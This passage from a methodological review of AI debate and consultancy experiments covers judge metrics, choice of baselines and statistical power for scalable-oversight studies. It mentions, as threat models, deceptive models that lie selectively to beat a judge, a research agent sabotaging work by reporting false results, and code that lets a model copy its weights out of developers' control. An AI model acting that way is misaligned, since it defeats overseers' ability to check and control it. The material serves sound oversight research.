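Accuracy and balanced accuracy show gains in the same comparisons, but the sizes of those gains often differ. The largest difference is in a comparison of debate with consultancy on programming solutions, where the gain was 7.6 points in accuracy and 14.3 in balanced accuracy. About 26% of the solutions were wrong. The judge accepted roughly 61% of these after a consultancy and 33% after a debate, while its acceptance rate for correct solutions barely changed. That 28-point drop adds about 7 points to accuracy, because wrong solutions were about a quarter of the total, and 14 points to balanced accuracy, which gives them half of the weight.

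The May study defines "false positive rate" differently from the February study, so readers have to calculate the 61% and 33% themselves. The May study divides the number of wrong solutions accepted by the number of all verdicts, which gives 16.0% and 8.7%. Comparing the 8.7% with February's 90% would greatly exaggerate the improvement.

Michael is also right that earlier studies had no need for a special score. They assigned the answer at random, so half of the answers were wrong and accuracy equaled balanced accuracy. The question of whether to use one arises only when a model picks its own answer. Michael doubted that this setup counts as debate, since a critic who may agree with the solution is more like a grader's aid than an opponent. Elasky and colleagues accepted that their version is not adversarial and said they wanted to test both kinds in training.

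Even a score for how well a judge separates correct from wrong answers can hide which kind of mistake a protocol prevents. When the Opus judge saw only a puzzle and a proposed solution, it rejected many correct solutions. Adding the critic's opening statement raised its acceptance of correct solutions by 33.3 points and of wrong ones by 8.5. J rose by 0.25, a large improvement, but a developer who only wanted to avoid rewarding wrong answers would have been slightly worse off. With the Gemini judge, the critic's statement lowered acceptance of wrong solutions by 20.5 points and raised acceptance of correct ones by 12.3. Studies should therefore report both acceptance rates alongside any single score.

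### Counting real and invented flaws

A similar problem arose in earlier studies of written critiques. A critic that makes more complaints will find more real flaws but also invent more. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, people became harsher with a model's help, but this alone did not show they were finding real flaws.

The researchers dealt with this by asking people to write summaries that were wrong in some way that was hard to detect, and to record the flaw. Other people then criticized the summaries, with or without critiques from a model. They found the planted flaw 45% of the time with the model's critiques and 27% of the time without them. The people who wrote the misleading summaries also judged whether each criticism was valid. The valid share hardly changed (73% without help and 71% with it), while the number of valid criticisms per summary rose from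 0.62 to 0.96.

This is good evidence that the help exposed real flaws. But if the valid share stays level while the total grows, the number of invalid criticisms must also grow. The published figures imply an increase from roughly 0.23 to 0.39 per summary. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to the invalid criticisms. Checking and dismissing one takes a little time, but one that lowers the reward for a good summary acts as a false negative.

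*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) measured both kinds of mistake in critiques of computer code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and described each bug. For each critique of these programs, raters recorded whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it covered all the serious problems, and whether it included nitpicks or reported bugs that did not exist. A single quality rating would not have separated these. Depending on their needs, readers might prefer a critique that identifies a serious bug but also makes a false claim, or one that makes no mistakes but mentions only two trivial points.

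The critic, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained for this task, caught far more inserted bugs than experienced contractors did, but it also invented more problems. The researchers could adjust this balance by making the critic choose longer or shorter critiques, but every gain in coverage of the real problems brought more spurious claims. People working with the critic wrote fairly complete reviews with fewer spurious claims than the critic alone made at a similar level of coverage.

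Plotting the whole curve is better than comparing single points, because a critic (or a judge) can move along its curve just by becoming stricter. A protocol is an improvement only if it leads to fewer mistakes of one kind for the same number of the other. The AUC that Wang used to compare judges before training serves a similar purpose, since it depends on how a judge ranks answers and not on the judge's threshold.

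A curve still doesn't show which point on it to use. McAleese and colleagues wrote that they did not know what balance would be best for training. Finding out would have required collecting a separate set of human ratings and training a separate model for each point on the curve, which was too expensive. They assumed instead that catching more bugs would lead to better training data, but acknowledged that a critic might introduce consistent biases of its own.

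Another test shows how hard it is to evaluate critiques without planted flaws. The researchers ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a contractor had rated "flawless". When the critic reported a problem, contractors who read its critique agreed in 24% of cases that the problem was serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received similarly poor ratings. The difference suggests that the first contractors had missed many real problems, but some of it could come from critiques that persuaded people of problems that weren't there. These answers had no recorded flaws to check the critiques against.

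Planted flaws have the opposite weakness because people choose them. McAleese and colleagues found that inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to notice than bugs that contractors had caught in ordinary work. A critic could become very good at finding the kind of bug that contractors insert without improving as much at finding the kind that models write.

### Average and worst-case errors

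All of these scores are averages over questions that researchers selected, but a deceptive model can choose when to lie. Suppose a judge's squared-error agent score difference (ASD) favors honesty by 1.4 on 99 questions but is −1.8 on the hundredth. The average is 1.37, about the same as for the debates that Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues tested. On the hundredth question, though, the judge gives a lie a 95% probability of being true and the truth only 5%. A model that lies only on that question will score higher than one that is always honest.

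Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues suggested looking at the judge's worst cases as well as its average, since a judge with a high average could still make a single mistake that does serious harm. They give the example of one piece of vulnerable code that gets past the judge and lets a model copy its own weights out of the developer's control.

However, the lowest ASD in a sample is difficult to use. It tends to fall as researchers add questions, so studies of different sizes are not comparable, and a single error in the answer key can determine it. Averaging the lowest 5% of scores would reduce both problems, but it would need far more questions than the 100 in their experiment, which would give only five scores to average.

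It also matters whether the judge makes its mistakes at random or repeats them. The judge with the critique in the invented experiment accepts half of the wrong answers. If every wrong answer has a 50% chance of acceptance, each receives less reward on average than a correct answer, which the judge accepts 83% of the time. But if half of the wrong answers have some feature that always convinces the judge, those answers receive a reward every time, and training will teach the model to produce more of them. The judge would have the same accuracy, balanced accuracy, J, macro-F1 and Matthews correlation in both cases. To tell the cases apart, researchers can ask for several independent verdicts on each answer and look for wrong answers that the judge accepts nearly every time.

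Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) rely on the same distinction in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*. They expect random errors by human judges to cancel out over training, and they worry only about systematic ones. A safety case is an argument, backed by evidence, that people can safely use a system in a particular setting. Theirs concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results.

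Buhl and colleagues argue from error rates in three steps. After debate training, the agent makes mistakes in at most a fraction ε′ of cases. Training continues while the agent works, which keeps the rate from rising above a slightly higher limit, ε. Finally, the company must show that an agent with error rate ε cannot cause an unacceptable outcome. For this step, they treat every remaining error as if a highly competent adversary had chosen it. The agent is then safe only if successful sabotage would take more bad actions than the error rate allows.

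Buhl and colleagues assign no values to these quantities, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions before the company resets its computers, and ε is 0.1%. The agent will take up to 10 bad actions on average. If sabotage requires 100, the company has a comfortable margin. If a single bad action is enough, 0.1% is too high, and the company would need an error rate of about one in a million to keep the expected number of bad actions at 0.01. An oversight experiment with a few hundred questions is far too small to verify such a rate.

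The safety case therefore works only where a few errors can't do great harm. Buhl and colleagues say this condition probably won't hold for the most dangerous superhuman systems. They add a check in which the company would use the agent's final research paper only if it passed every one of several debates. If each debate made mistakes independently, at the same rates as the invented judge with the critique, a bad paper would pass five debates 3% of the time, instead of 50% for a single debate. A good paper would pass only 39% of the time, instead of 83%. If the judge made the same mistake in every debate, repeating the debate would not reduce false positives.

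Treating every error as the worst possible one may be too pessimistic. Buhl and colleagues think it plausible that people make fewer mistakes about severe problems than about minor ones, in which case the errors they miss would mostly be harmless. Researchers could test this by recording how serious each accepted mistake is. In the 2022 critique study, people similarly graded flaws from minor to critical. With the model's help, they found more flaws at every level, but most of the additional ones were minor.

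## Which baseline a gain should be measured against

A gain is the difference between two scores, so it depends on the baseline as well as the protocol. Debate has looked strong or weak partly because of the baseline used. In the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues, people were right 70.1% of the time after a debate, which was 10.1 points better than after a consultancy but only 6.9 points better than before the debate. In the 2026 study by Carro and colleagues, people scored 8.8 points higher after debate than after consultancy, and 16.3 points higher than before the debate. The before-and-after gain was larger because the debate group had started with more mistaken beliefs.

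### What each baseline controls for

Measuring a gain against the accuracy of the judge working alone controls for the judge's prior knowledge. Carro and colleagues argue that researchers can't tell what a debate contributed unless they know what the judge believed beforehand. Two of their model judges, given no instructions about what to believe, were about 85% accurate before debate. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy to 90% (p = 0.044) and lowered Claude Sonnet 4's to 79% (p = 0.068). Someone who saw only the final scores might have counted both as successes.

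Comparing debate with a baseline in which the judge sees a proposed answer but no arguments isolates the effect of the arguments. This baseline is also hard for consultancy to beat. In the February 2026 experiments by Elasky and Nakasako, judges who saw answers without arguments did about as well as judges did with consultancy.

Consultancy controls for the effect of hearing a stronger model argue its case, so any advantage debate has over consultancy should come from the opponent. Consultancy also resembles how people use AI now. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a consultancy judge. But in ordinary use the model chooses its own answer, as in open consultancy.

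Debate also costs more than a single consultancy because two models have to write arguments. A second consultant controls for this extra computation.

Finally, when a study hides a text from the judge, the score of a judge who can read it usually serves as the ceiling.

### Nine tasks and four judges

Kenton and colleagues (2024) made the widest early comparison of these baselines. They sampled 128 questions from each of nine collections and gave each question one right and one wrong answer. In three collections, the debaters and consultants could read a text that the judge could not see, such as a story or a Wikipedia article. Five others had no hidden text and covered exam questions, mathematics, logic, common misconceptions and graduate-level science. The ninth used questions with images, which the judge could also see.

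Gemini Pro 1.5 played the debaters and consultants. The judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself, though only the last could judge questions with images.

| Task | Debate compared with random consultancy | Debate compared with the judge alone |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Text hidden from the judge | Better | Better for three judges, no better for Gemma 7B |
| Nothing hidden | Better | Better for GPT-3.5 (p = 0.037), no clear difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 (p = 0.1), worse for Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 |
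| Questions with images | Better | No clear difference (p = 0.11) |

Debate beat random consultancy on every task. Previous studies had shown this only for questions about stories. (The lead on images is described as significant in the main text but not in an appendix.) Debate consistently beat the judge alone only where the debaters could give the judge information it couldn't otherwise get. This agrees with Khan and colleagues' result that debates about stories beat both baselines.

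When nothing was hidden from the judge, the results for the weakest and strongest judges are less relevant to oversight. Gemma 7B was probably too weak to follow the arguments, and Gemini Pro 1.5 was judging debates between copies of itself, so it had no disadvantage. Debate helped the other two judges, GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0, only slightly or not at all.

All four judges did better when they could read the hidden text than they did with any protocol. Kenton and colleagues say strong evidence for debate would have been a significant lead over the judge alone, or even accuracy equal to that of a judge with the text. They did not think their results met either standard.

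The obvious changes to the debate settings made little difference. Judges were about as accurate after one round as after three, and letting debaters pick the best of four arguments did not clearly help. Asking judges to reason step by step sometimes lowered their accuracy. More persuasive debaters raised accuracy when the text was hidden from judges, but they mattered less on the other tasks, perhaps because judges relied less on the debaters there.

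Poor judging may explain the missing advantage. Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had misjudged on tasks where no information was hidden from the judge. Of the 12 about logic, 11 went wrong because the judge made its own logical mistake, often after the losing debater had correctly identified the flaw in the other side's argument. The other 12, about common misconceptions, are less informative because half of the questions were ambiguous. The researchers suggest that models have been trained to answer questions directly but rarely to judge debates, and that some practice at judging might produce the advantage.

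### A consultant who is wrong half the time

Kenton and colleagues also warn that random consultancy is probably a weak baseline because the consultant defends the wrong answer half the time. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues take debate's win over random consultancy to show that always hearing both sides is better than hearing only the wrong side half the time. They consider this worth knowing, but think it does little to help find the best protocol.

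The choice of consultancy baseline can greatly change the gain measured for debate. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time when the consultant defends the correct answer and 40% of the time when it defends the wrong one. In random consultancy, where the consultant is equally likely to be assigned either answer, the judge is right 65% of the time. In open consultancy, the consultant chooses which answer to defend. If it chooses correctly on 84% of questions, the judge's accuracy rises to 82%, although the judge is no better at evaluating arguments. Letting the model choose doesn't affect accuracy in debate, because both answers are defended whichever one the model prefers. If the judge is right in 75% of debates, accuracy in debate is 10 points higher than in random consultancy but 7 points lower than in open consultancy.

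Debate similarly lost its lead in accuracy when Kenton and colleagues kept only the consultancies in which Gemini Pro 1.5 defended the answer it would have given anyway. Gemini's answers were right on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of those with nothing hidden, and 71% of those with images. On questions with a hidden text, judges did better under open consultancy than under open debate. On the other tasks, the strongest judge did about equally well under both, and weaker judges did better under open consultancy.

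In open consultancy, judges were about as likely to believe the consultant when it was wrong as when it was right. In open debate, judges rejected the model's wrong answers far more often, but they also rejected somewhat more of its correct ones. A developer who wants to avoid rewarding mistakes could therefore still prefer debate. The comparison of errors is not perfectly fair to open consultancy, because questions the consultant gets wrong are probably harder for the judge too, but judges in open debate faced the same difficult questions.

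The first published version of these results understated how well open consultancy did. Comments by Fabien Roger, who had proposed that baseline, prompted Kenton and colleagues to look for bugs. They found that they had selected sessions using the answer the judge would have given, rather than the consultant's answer. After they fixed this, weak judges were more accurate with open consultancy than with open debate.

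### Should the model choose its side?

Roger's proposal in *Open consultancy* was more ambitious than the version Kenton and colleagues tested. A developer first trains the consultant to choose an answer and defend it as convincingly as possible. For new questions, the developer accepts whatever answer the trained consultant chooses, without asking a judge. This relies on true answers usually being easier to defend than false ones.

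Roger uses a simple model to show how open consultancy could beat debate. In the model, arguments for true answers are slightly more convincing on average than arguments for false ones, but individual arguments vary a lot in how convincing they are. If the averages differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, the true argument is more convincing in only 56% of debates. A consultant who can't predict this variation does best by choosing the true answer every time, so open consultancy is right on every question. The judge's random errors affect individual debates, but they average out over the many rewards the consultant learns from.

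This example also assumes that arguments are equally convincing whether the judge hears them separately or side by side. Akbir Khan, first author of the 2024 study of persuasive debaters, objected that comparing arguments is the whole point of debate. A judge who knows little mathematics might find an argument that the square root of 3 is rational as plausible as an argument that it is irrational. The judge could accept both in separate consultancies, but in a debate each side can attack the other's argument, and the judge has to choose between them.

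Khan defends assigned sides by pointing to models that deceive on purpose. If a false answer is at least as easy to defend as the true one, a deceptive model can choose the false answer every time. Open consultancy would then always be wrong, while random assignment would make the model argue for the truth half of the time. Roger accepts that open consultancy can fail completely when the two answers are equally convincing, but replies that a developer who knew this would do better to toss a coin than to consult the model.

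Another researcher, who had worked on the earlier consultancy experiments, gave a different reason for the 50/50 split in the comments on *Open consultancy*. The researcher said that starting from 50% makes it easier to measure the information each protocol adds, because judges can't score well just by agreeing with an accurate model, but would not want to use random consultancy in practice. The researcher also argued that a model trained through debate should also be allowed to choose its answer, so open consultancy should be compared with open debate.

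Roger agreed that random consultancy is useful for learning how to make debate work. However, a developer who wants the best way to use an untrusted model should compare debate with the strongest alternative. This distinction seems the right way to settle most of the dispute. Random consultancy is a reasonable test of whether a judge can resist a misleading consultant, provided the consultant is good at misleading, but it provides little evidence about whether a developer should add a second debater.

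Roger gave a 70% chance that trained open consultancy would beat both random consultancy and debate on the story questions. Kenton and colleagues could not test this in 2024 because they did not train the consultants. The closest evidence is the one-player training on mathematics problems in Kenton and colleagues' 2026 study, where accuracy fell after an early peak. This counts against simply trusting a trained consultant, but the task was different, and the model also made honest mistakes on it. Roger sees open consultancy as a way of finding out what a model believes, so it would not catch those mistakes even if it worked as intended.

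### The same debates with a different judge

A comparison with open consultancy can still be unfair if the judge's instructions put one side at a disadvantage. Elasky and colleagues found this when they reran their most successful experiment on programming problems. They kept every solution, argument and critique, but collected new verdicts using a stronger judge, a simpler prompt, or both.

| Macro-F1, in points | Original judge and prompt | Original judge, simpler prompt | Stronger judge, original prompt | Stronger judge, simpler prompt |
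| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Answer only | 66.1 | 74.6 | 80.1 | 78.8 |
| Open consultancy | 69.2 | 77.4 | 80.5 | 82.0 |
| Debate | 83.3 | 84.7 | 83.7 | 83.9 |
| Debate's lead over consultancy | 14.0 | 7.3 | 3.3 | 1.9 (not significant) |

Debate's score hardly changed, while consultancy's rose by as much as 13 points. Most of the original 14-point lead therefore depended on how badly this judge did without a critic. (The leads differ slightly from the gaps between the scores above them because of rounding and small differences in the questions included.)

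The original prompt instructed the judge to treat the model's defense of its solution as biased, work through an example independently, name a specific failing input before rejecting a solution, and accept the solution when in doubt. In the transcripts that Elasky and colleagues examined, the judge often invented counterexamples, sometimes making arithmetic mistakes in them. Removing the instructions helped the smaller judge when it saw only one side and made little difference when it also saw a critic. Elasky and colleagues regard 7.3 points as the more reliable estimate of the critic's benefit for this judge.

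Using the simpler prompt can also skew the comparison. With a pair of gpt-oss models, it lowered the score in all conditions, by 2.4 points in consultancy and 5.5 in debate. Formatting caused part of the drop, since the share of debate verdicts that the researchers' software could read fell from over 99% to 87%. It would be fairer to choose the best prompt for each condition on one set of questions and compare the results on another.

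The 3.3-point difference doesn't show how much debate helps a judge who knows less than the models being judged, because the stronger judge was the same model as the debaters. It does show that a more capable judge can provide much of the same benefit as a critic. Adding a critic helped the original judge slightly more than switching to the stronger judge without a critic did. This matters because developers of very capable models may have no stronger judge available.

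The judge's score should also be compared with the critic's own score for labeling solutions right or wrong. In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 was within 3 points of the critic's, so a developer could have got similar results by accepting the critic's label and ignoring the judge. The score alone would not show whether a judge had checked carefully or trusted a good critic. But the transcript reviews suggest that these judges did more than repeat the critic, since 91% to 100% of their correct verdicts after full debates involved some checking of their own.

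### Matching the cost of debate

To test whether debate did better because it used more computation, Elasky and colleagues gave the judge two consultants instead of one. Each wrote and defended its own solution without seeing the other's, and the judge gave a verdict on both.

With the larger pair of Qwen models, adding a second consultant raised macro-F1 from 69.5 to 71.7, a gain that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). With the smaller pair, it lowered the score from 69.4 to 63.8 (p = 0.003). Debate scored 83.3 with the larger pair, so more one-sided argument did not help as much as a critic there. The smaller pair's results are less informative about debate's advantage because debate had no advantage with those models.

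This control is limited because Elasky and colleagues compared two consultants with one, not directly with debate, and did so only on programming problems with the original prompt. A second consultant also gives the judge a second solution to evaluate, whereas a critic comments on the first one. Another way to use the extra computation would be to ask the same judge for several verdicts on one solution and take the majority. Kenton and colleagues cite earlier research in which models that debated reasoning problems among themselves did no better than a majority vote over the same number of answers. That research didn't involve a weaker judge, but it is a good reason to include a majority vote as a baseline.

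In one of Arnesen and colleagues' baselines, a single judge saw arguments from two consultants, one for each answer, who never replied to each other. Recchia and colleagues note that this was the strongest baseline in that study. When debate beats this baseline, the difference can't be due to the judge hearing only one side, so the comparison is a better test of whether debaters' replies to each other help.

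### An unaided judge and missing information

The judge's accuracy without help can be a misleading baseline when a protocol supplies information the judge lacked. Suppose a judge who has not read a story gives each of two answers a 50% chance, and a model that has read it picks the right one 90% of the time. Under OpenTrust, a protocol in which the judge believes whatever the model chooses, accuracy rises from 50% to 90%. The entire gain comes from the model's knowledge, since the judge evaluates nothing. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues argue that this problem extends beyond hidden texts, because protocols also differ in how much reasoning they supply, and it isn't clear how to adjust for that.

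The agent score difference (ASD) avoids the problem because it compares the model's reward for telling the truth with its reward for lying. In the example, the unaided judge gives both answers the same probability, so the model earns the same reward either way and ASD is zero. ASD is also zero under OpenTrust. Information raises ASD only if it leads the judge to favor the truth.

A developer could also use the unaided judge for training, by rewarding the model whenever it agrees with the judge's own guess. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues compare this to supervised learning, where a model learns from labels people supply. The judge's ignorance is then a disadvantage of the training method, so it is fair to credit debate for reducing that disadvantage. In their experiment, debate scored slightly above this baseline and consultancy scored well below it.

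### What a gain over each baseline shows

These are the most favorable conclusions that a gain in accuracy can support, assuming the difference is not due to chance.

| Debate beats | A reader can conclude | The gain could still come from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The judge alone | The help made verdicts more accurate | Missing information, or trust in a model that is usually right |
| The judge with a proposed answer | The arguments helped the judge check the answer | One-sided argument that would have helped as much |
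| Random consultancy | Debate protects the judge better from a consultant who is often wrong | Harm done by consultancy, with debate no better than no help |
| Open consultancy | A critic or opponent adds something to the model's own case | Extra computation, or a prompt that handicaps the judge without a critic |
| Two consultants with their own answers | More one-sided argument does not explain the gain | The different number of solutions to judge |
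| The judge with the full text | Debate helps even when the judge could read all the evidence | A judge who handles long texts badly |

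## How many judgments it takes to detect a gain

A gain over any baseline could be luck. Suppose people are right 60% of the time alone and 70% of the time with a protocol's help, and researchers collect 100 independent judgments in each condition. The observed gain will differ from the true 10 points because each sample contains different people and questions. The standard error is the typical size of that difference:

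standard error = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies and n is the number of judgments in each condition. The formula gives a standard error of 6.7 points. At the usual 5% level, a gain is significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or 13 points. The true gain is 10 points, so the study will detect it only when chance adds at least 3 more. The probability of this, about a third, is the study's power. Low power also makes significant results misleading, because any significant gain here is at least 13 points, which overstates the true gain.

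Researchers usually aim for 80% power. The true difference then has to be about 2.8 standard errors: 1.96 to reach significance, and 0.84 more so that bad luck rarely pulls the result below the threshold. Solving for n gives

judgments per condition = 7.85 × (p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / (p₁ − p₂)²

| Accuracies to tell apart | Judgments needed in each condition |
| --- | ---: |
| 60% and 80% | about 80 |
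| 60% and 70% | about 350 |
| 72% and 77% | about 1,190 |
| 60% and 65% | about 1,470 |
| 60% and 62% | about 9,330 |

Halving the difference to be detected roughly quadruples the number of judgments needed. The same formula gives the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true difference that a study of a given size would usually find. With 100 judgments per condition and a starting accuracy of 60%, the minimum detectable effect is about 18 points. The 2023 study by Michael and colleagues had 154 human debates and 96 consultancies, enough to detect a difference of about 14 points. The observed difference was 10 points, so an exact repeat could easily fail to reach significance even if the true difference is 10.

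The same sample can be large enough to detect a difference in one score and far too small for another. In the invented experiment, the judge is right 73.8% of the time with the explanation and 73.1% with the critique. This difference of 0.7 points is a third of its standard error (2.0 points), and reliably detecting a true difference that small would take about 62,000 answers per condition. But in balanced accuracy, which gives more weight to the wrong answers the judge catches, the critique leads by 9.5 points, nearly five times the standard error of 1.9 points.

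### Comparing verdicts on the same questions

These calculations treat the two conditions as separate samples. If the same judge assesses the same questions in both, researchers can compare the verdicts one by one. Questions on which the judge is right both times, or wrong both times, reveal nothing about which condition is better. McNemar's test therefore uses only the verdicts that changed. If b verdicts went from wrong to right and c went from right to wrong, then

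z = (b − c) / √(b + c)

and the change is significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

The invented explanation raised the number of correct verdicts from 720 to 738, a gain of 0.9 standard errors if the two counts come from separate samples. When the same items are judged both times, the result depends on how many verdicts changed. If 63 improved and 45 got worse, z is 1.7, but if 115 improved and 97 got worse, z is 1.2. The gain isn't significant in either case, though the evidence for it is stronger when fewer verdicts changed in total.

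Judging the same questions with and without help can greatly reduce the size of a study. Detecting a difference between 72% and 77% accuracy takes two separate samples of about 1,190 judgments each. If the help corrects 10% of verdicts and corrupts 5%, about 470 questions judged both ways are enough. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends this kind of question-by-question comparison for language models, and *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research in which it was several times more powerful than comparing averages.

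Human judges are harder to pair across conditions because they remember questions. Researchers can ask each judge for a verdict before and after the protocol, as Carro and colleagues did, but the change then includes any effect of thinking about the question again. Alternatively, different people can judge the same questions in each condition, which controls for question difficulty but not for differences between judges.

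### Repeated judgments

The counts in the table assume that every judgment is independent. If 100 people each give ten verdicts, some will be consistently better than others, so the 1,000 verdicts contain less information than verdicts from 1,000 people. The usual correction divides the number of verdicts by

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

where m is the number of verdicts per person and ρ is the correlation between two verdicts by the same person. If ρ is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 and the 1,000 verdicts are worth about 526. The same correction applies to several verdicts on one question. It matters most when each person works in only one condition, since differences in ability largely cancel when everyone works in both.

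Ignoring this can make a study look far more precise than it is. *evalci* (2026), which describes software for comparing language models, cites evidence that correct standard errors can be more than three times as large as those researchers typically report. Tripling the standard error is equivalent to losing eight ninths of the sample.

One remedy is to bootstrap whole questions instead of single verdicts. Elasky and colleagues drew 10,000 random samples of their problems and recalculated macro-F1 for both protocols on each sample. This kept the comparison paired and gave a confidence interval for macro-F1, which has no simple formula for its standard error. In Carro and colleagues' study, judges discussed debates in groups, which created a different kind of dependence. They calculated the net change in correct answers for each discussion room, then randomly flipped the signs of these changes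 to see how large a total change could arise by chance.

Testing many differences also raises the chance of a false positive. If 20 independent comparisons involve no real difference, the chance that at least one will be significant at the 5% level is 64%. The Holm correction limits this risk by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. Elasky and colleagues made about 30 comparisons and did not correct across all of them, but their three main gains remain significant after a correction for the five main tests.

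In the human results of Carro and colleagues, 19 judges in the debate condition changed from wrong to right and 4 from right to wrong. An exact McNemar's test on these counts gives p = 0.003, while the published value, corrected for multiple comparisons, is 0.028. A researcher planning ten comparisons would need about 70% more judgments than for a single comparison to keep 80% power at the strictest corrected threshold.

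### The null results of 2022

Two early studies are often cited as evidence that debate does not help people. The first, *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), gave crowdworkers 90 seconds to choose between two answers to a question about a story of around 5,000 words. In one condition, they saw only the story. In the second, they also saw short quotations that a professional writer had picked to support each answer, and the third added the writer's argument for each answer. The 194 participants alternated between conditions but never saw the same question twice.

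Accuracy is available for three groups of questions, which differ in how the researchers chose the wrong answer. Adding quotations raised accuracy by 3.8 to 9.8 points in these groups. Adding arguments then lowered it by 1.6 to 4.6 points.

The sample was large enough to make this null result informative. The released data cover 1,472 questions, each judged by three people in each condition, for about 4,400 judgments per condition. The minimum detectable effect would be 2.7 points if these judgments were independent, and 4.6 points if the three judgments on each question counted as only one. Since the observed change was negative in every group, a true gain of more than about 2 points is unlikely even under the more cautious assumption, although repeated judgments by the same workers add some uncertainty. The gain from quotations shows that the experiment could detect a useful form of help.

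However, the result covers only single arguments that people read in a hurry when they already had the story and the best quotations. Parrish and colleagues suggested that debate might need rebuttals, because neither writer in their study had responded to the other.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022) tested whether seeing arguments and counter-arguments made judges more accurate. Ten writers wrote the counter-arguments, and the judges were the best 16 of 32 people in a pilot. Judges had up to five minutes for each verdict and could abstain. Excluding abstentions, they were right 77.7% of the time with the arguments and counter-arguments and 81.0% without them. When the pay gave judges more reason to abstain if unsure, accuracy was 83.0% in both conditions. None of these differences was significant.

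This null result is much weaker because it rests on so few people. The published test has 12 degrees of freedom, which implies a paired comparison of 13 judges. Its power depends on how much the effect of the arguments varied between judges. If we assume a standard deviation of 10 points, the minimum detectable effect was about 8 points. The observed effect, averaged over both rounds and both pay schemes, was −1.7 points, with a 95% interval from about −8 to +4 under the same assumption. The experiment therefore gives some reason to doubt that the rebuttals produced a large gain, but a gain of 3 or 4 points would have been hard to detect. This evidence isn't enough to support the paper's general conclusion that debate is unhelpful for reading comprehension.

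### What a null result excludes

The minimum detectable effect describes a study's design, and the interval around the result shows which effects remain plausible given the data. Elasky and colleagues report both for the two model pairs for which debate did not beat consultancy.

| Programming problems, in points of macro-F1 | gpt-oss-120B and 20B | Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B |
| --- | ---: | ---: |
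| Observed gain from debate | +1.4 | −0.2 |
| Minimum detectable effect | 3.3 | 4.6 |
| 95% interval for the gain | −0.9 to +3.7 | −3.4 to +3.1 |

They conclude that these results rule out only gains larger than about 3 to 5 points. This is more useful than saying that debate had no effect, because a developer can decide whether a 3-point gain would justify using a critic. The intervals are slightly better for this purpose than the minimum detectable effects. For the gpt-oss pair, a 3.5-point gain is above the minimum detectable effect but still inside the interval.

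The puzzle results are much less precise than the programming results because there were only 120 puzzles, compared with 976 programming problems. The Opus pair gained 15.7 points on the puzzles, with an interval from 6.2 to 25.8. The width of this interval implies a minimum detectable effect of about 14 points. If debate had produced a true gain of 7 points, the experiment would probably not have detected it, and the pair would have looked like another failure.

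Researchers who want to show that two protocols perform equally well can use an equivalence test. They decide in advance the largest difference they would consider unimportant, then check whether the whole confidence interval for the difference falls within that margin. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* combines this test with a comparison of two samples from the same model, where a sound method should find no difference.

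### When only one change is significant

Carro and colleagues found that human judges became significantly more accurate after debate, but not after consultancy. Showing that debate was better than consultancy requires a separate test of the difference between the two gains. Suppose one protocol raises accuracy by 10 points and another by 5, each with a standard error of 5. The first gain is significant and the second is not, but the difference between them is 5 points with a standard error of about 7, which is not significant.

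The published percentages allow a direct test for the 92 debate judges and 80 consultancy judges. Each row of this table is calculated from those percentages, without correction for multiple tests.

| Debate compared with consultancy | Difference | 95% interval | p |
| --- | ---: | ---: | ---: |
| Final accuracy | +8.9 points | −6 to +24 | 0.24 |
| Final accuracy, adjusted for the first verdict | +12 points | −1 to +26 | 0.08 |
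| Change in accuracy | +18.8 points | +2 to +36 | 0.03 |

The answers differ because the debate group happened to start 10 points lower. Comparing final accuracy ignores that disadvantage, while comparing changes probably overcorrects for it, because a group with more wrong answers also has more room to improve. The middle row calculates the difference separately for judges who began with the right answer and judges who began with the wrong one, then averages the two, weighted by the number of judges in each. Under this comparison, the fairest of the three, debate's advantage is likely but unproven.

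The evidence is clearer that judges were much less likely to abandon a right answer after debate than after consultancy (p of about 0.001). This comparison was chosen after seeing the data, so it deserves some suspicion, although the COVID-19 study by Rahman and colleagues found a difference in the same direction.

Carro and colleagues calculated a sample size in advance. They planned to test the interaction between protocol and prior belief, or how much a protocol's effect depends on whether the judge starts with a true or false general belief. To detect a medium effect (f = 0.25) with 80% power, they needed at least 200 people, 20 in each of ten groups, and they ended up with 507.

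A medium effect (f = 0.25) is a large difference when the outcome is a right or wrong answer. For two equal groups that are right about half the time, it corresponds to a difference of 25 percentage points. With 92 judges in one protocol and 80 in the other, the minimum detectable difference in final accuracy was about 21 points. Detecting the observed difference of 8.9 points would take about 490 judges per protocol.

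The same caution applies to their evidence that debate's benefit carries over to related questions. Final accuracy was almost identical whether the last question concerned the statement just debated or a different one on the same topic, but the interval for the difference ran from −15.0 to +13.3 points. Accuracy on the related question could therefore be 13 points lower, which would erase most of the 16-point gain from debate.

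### Thousands of verdicts from AI judges

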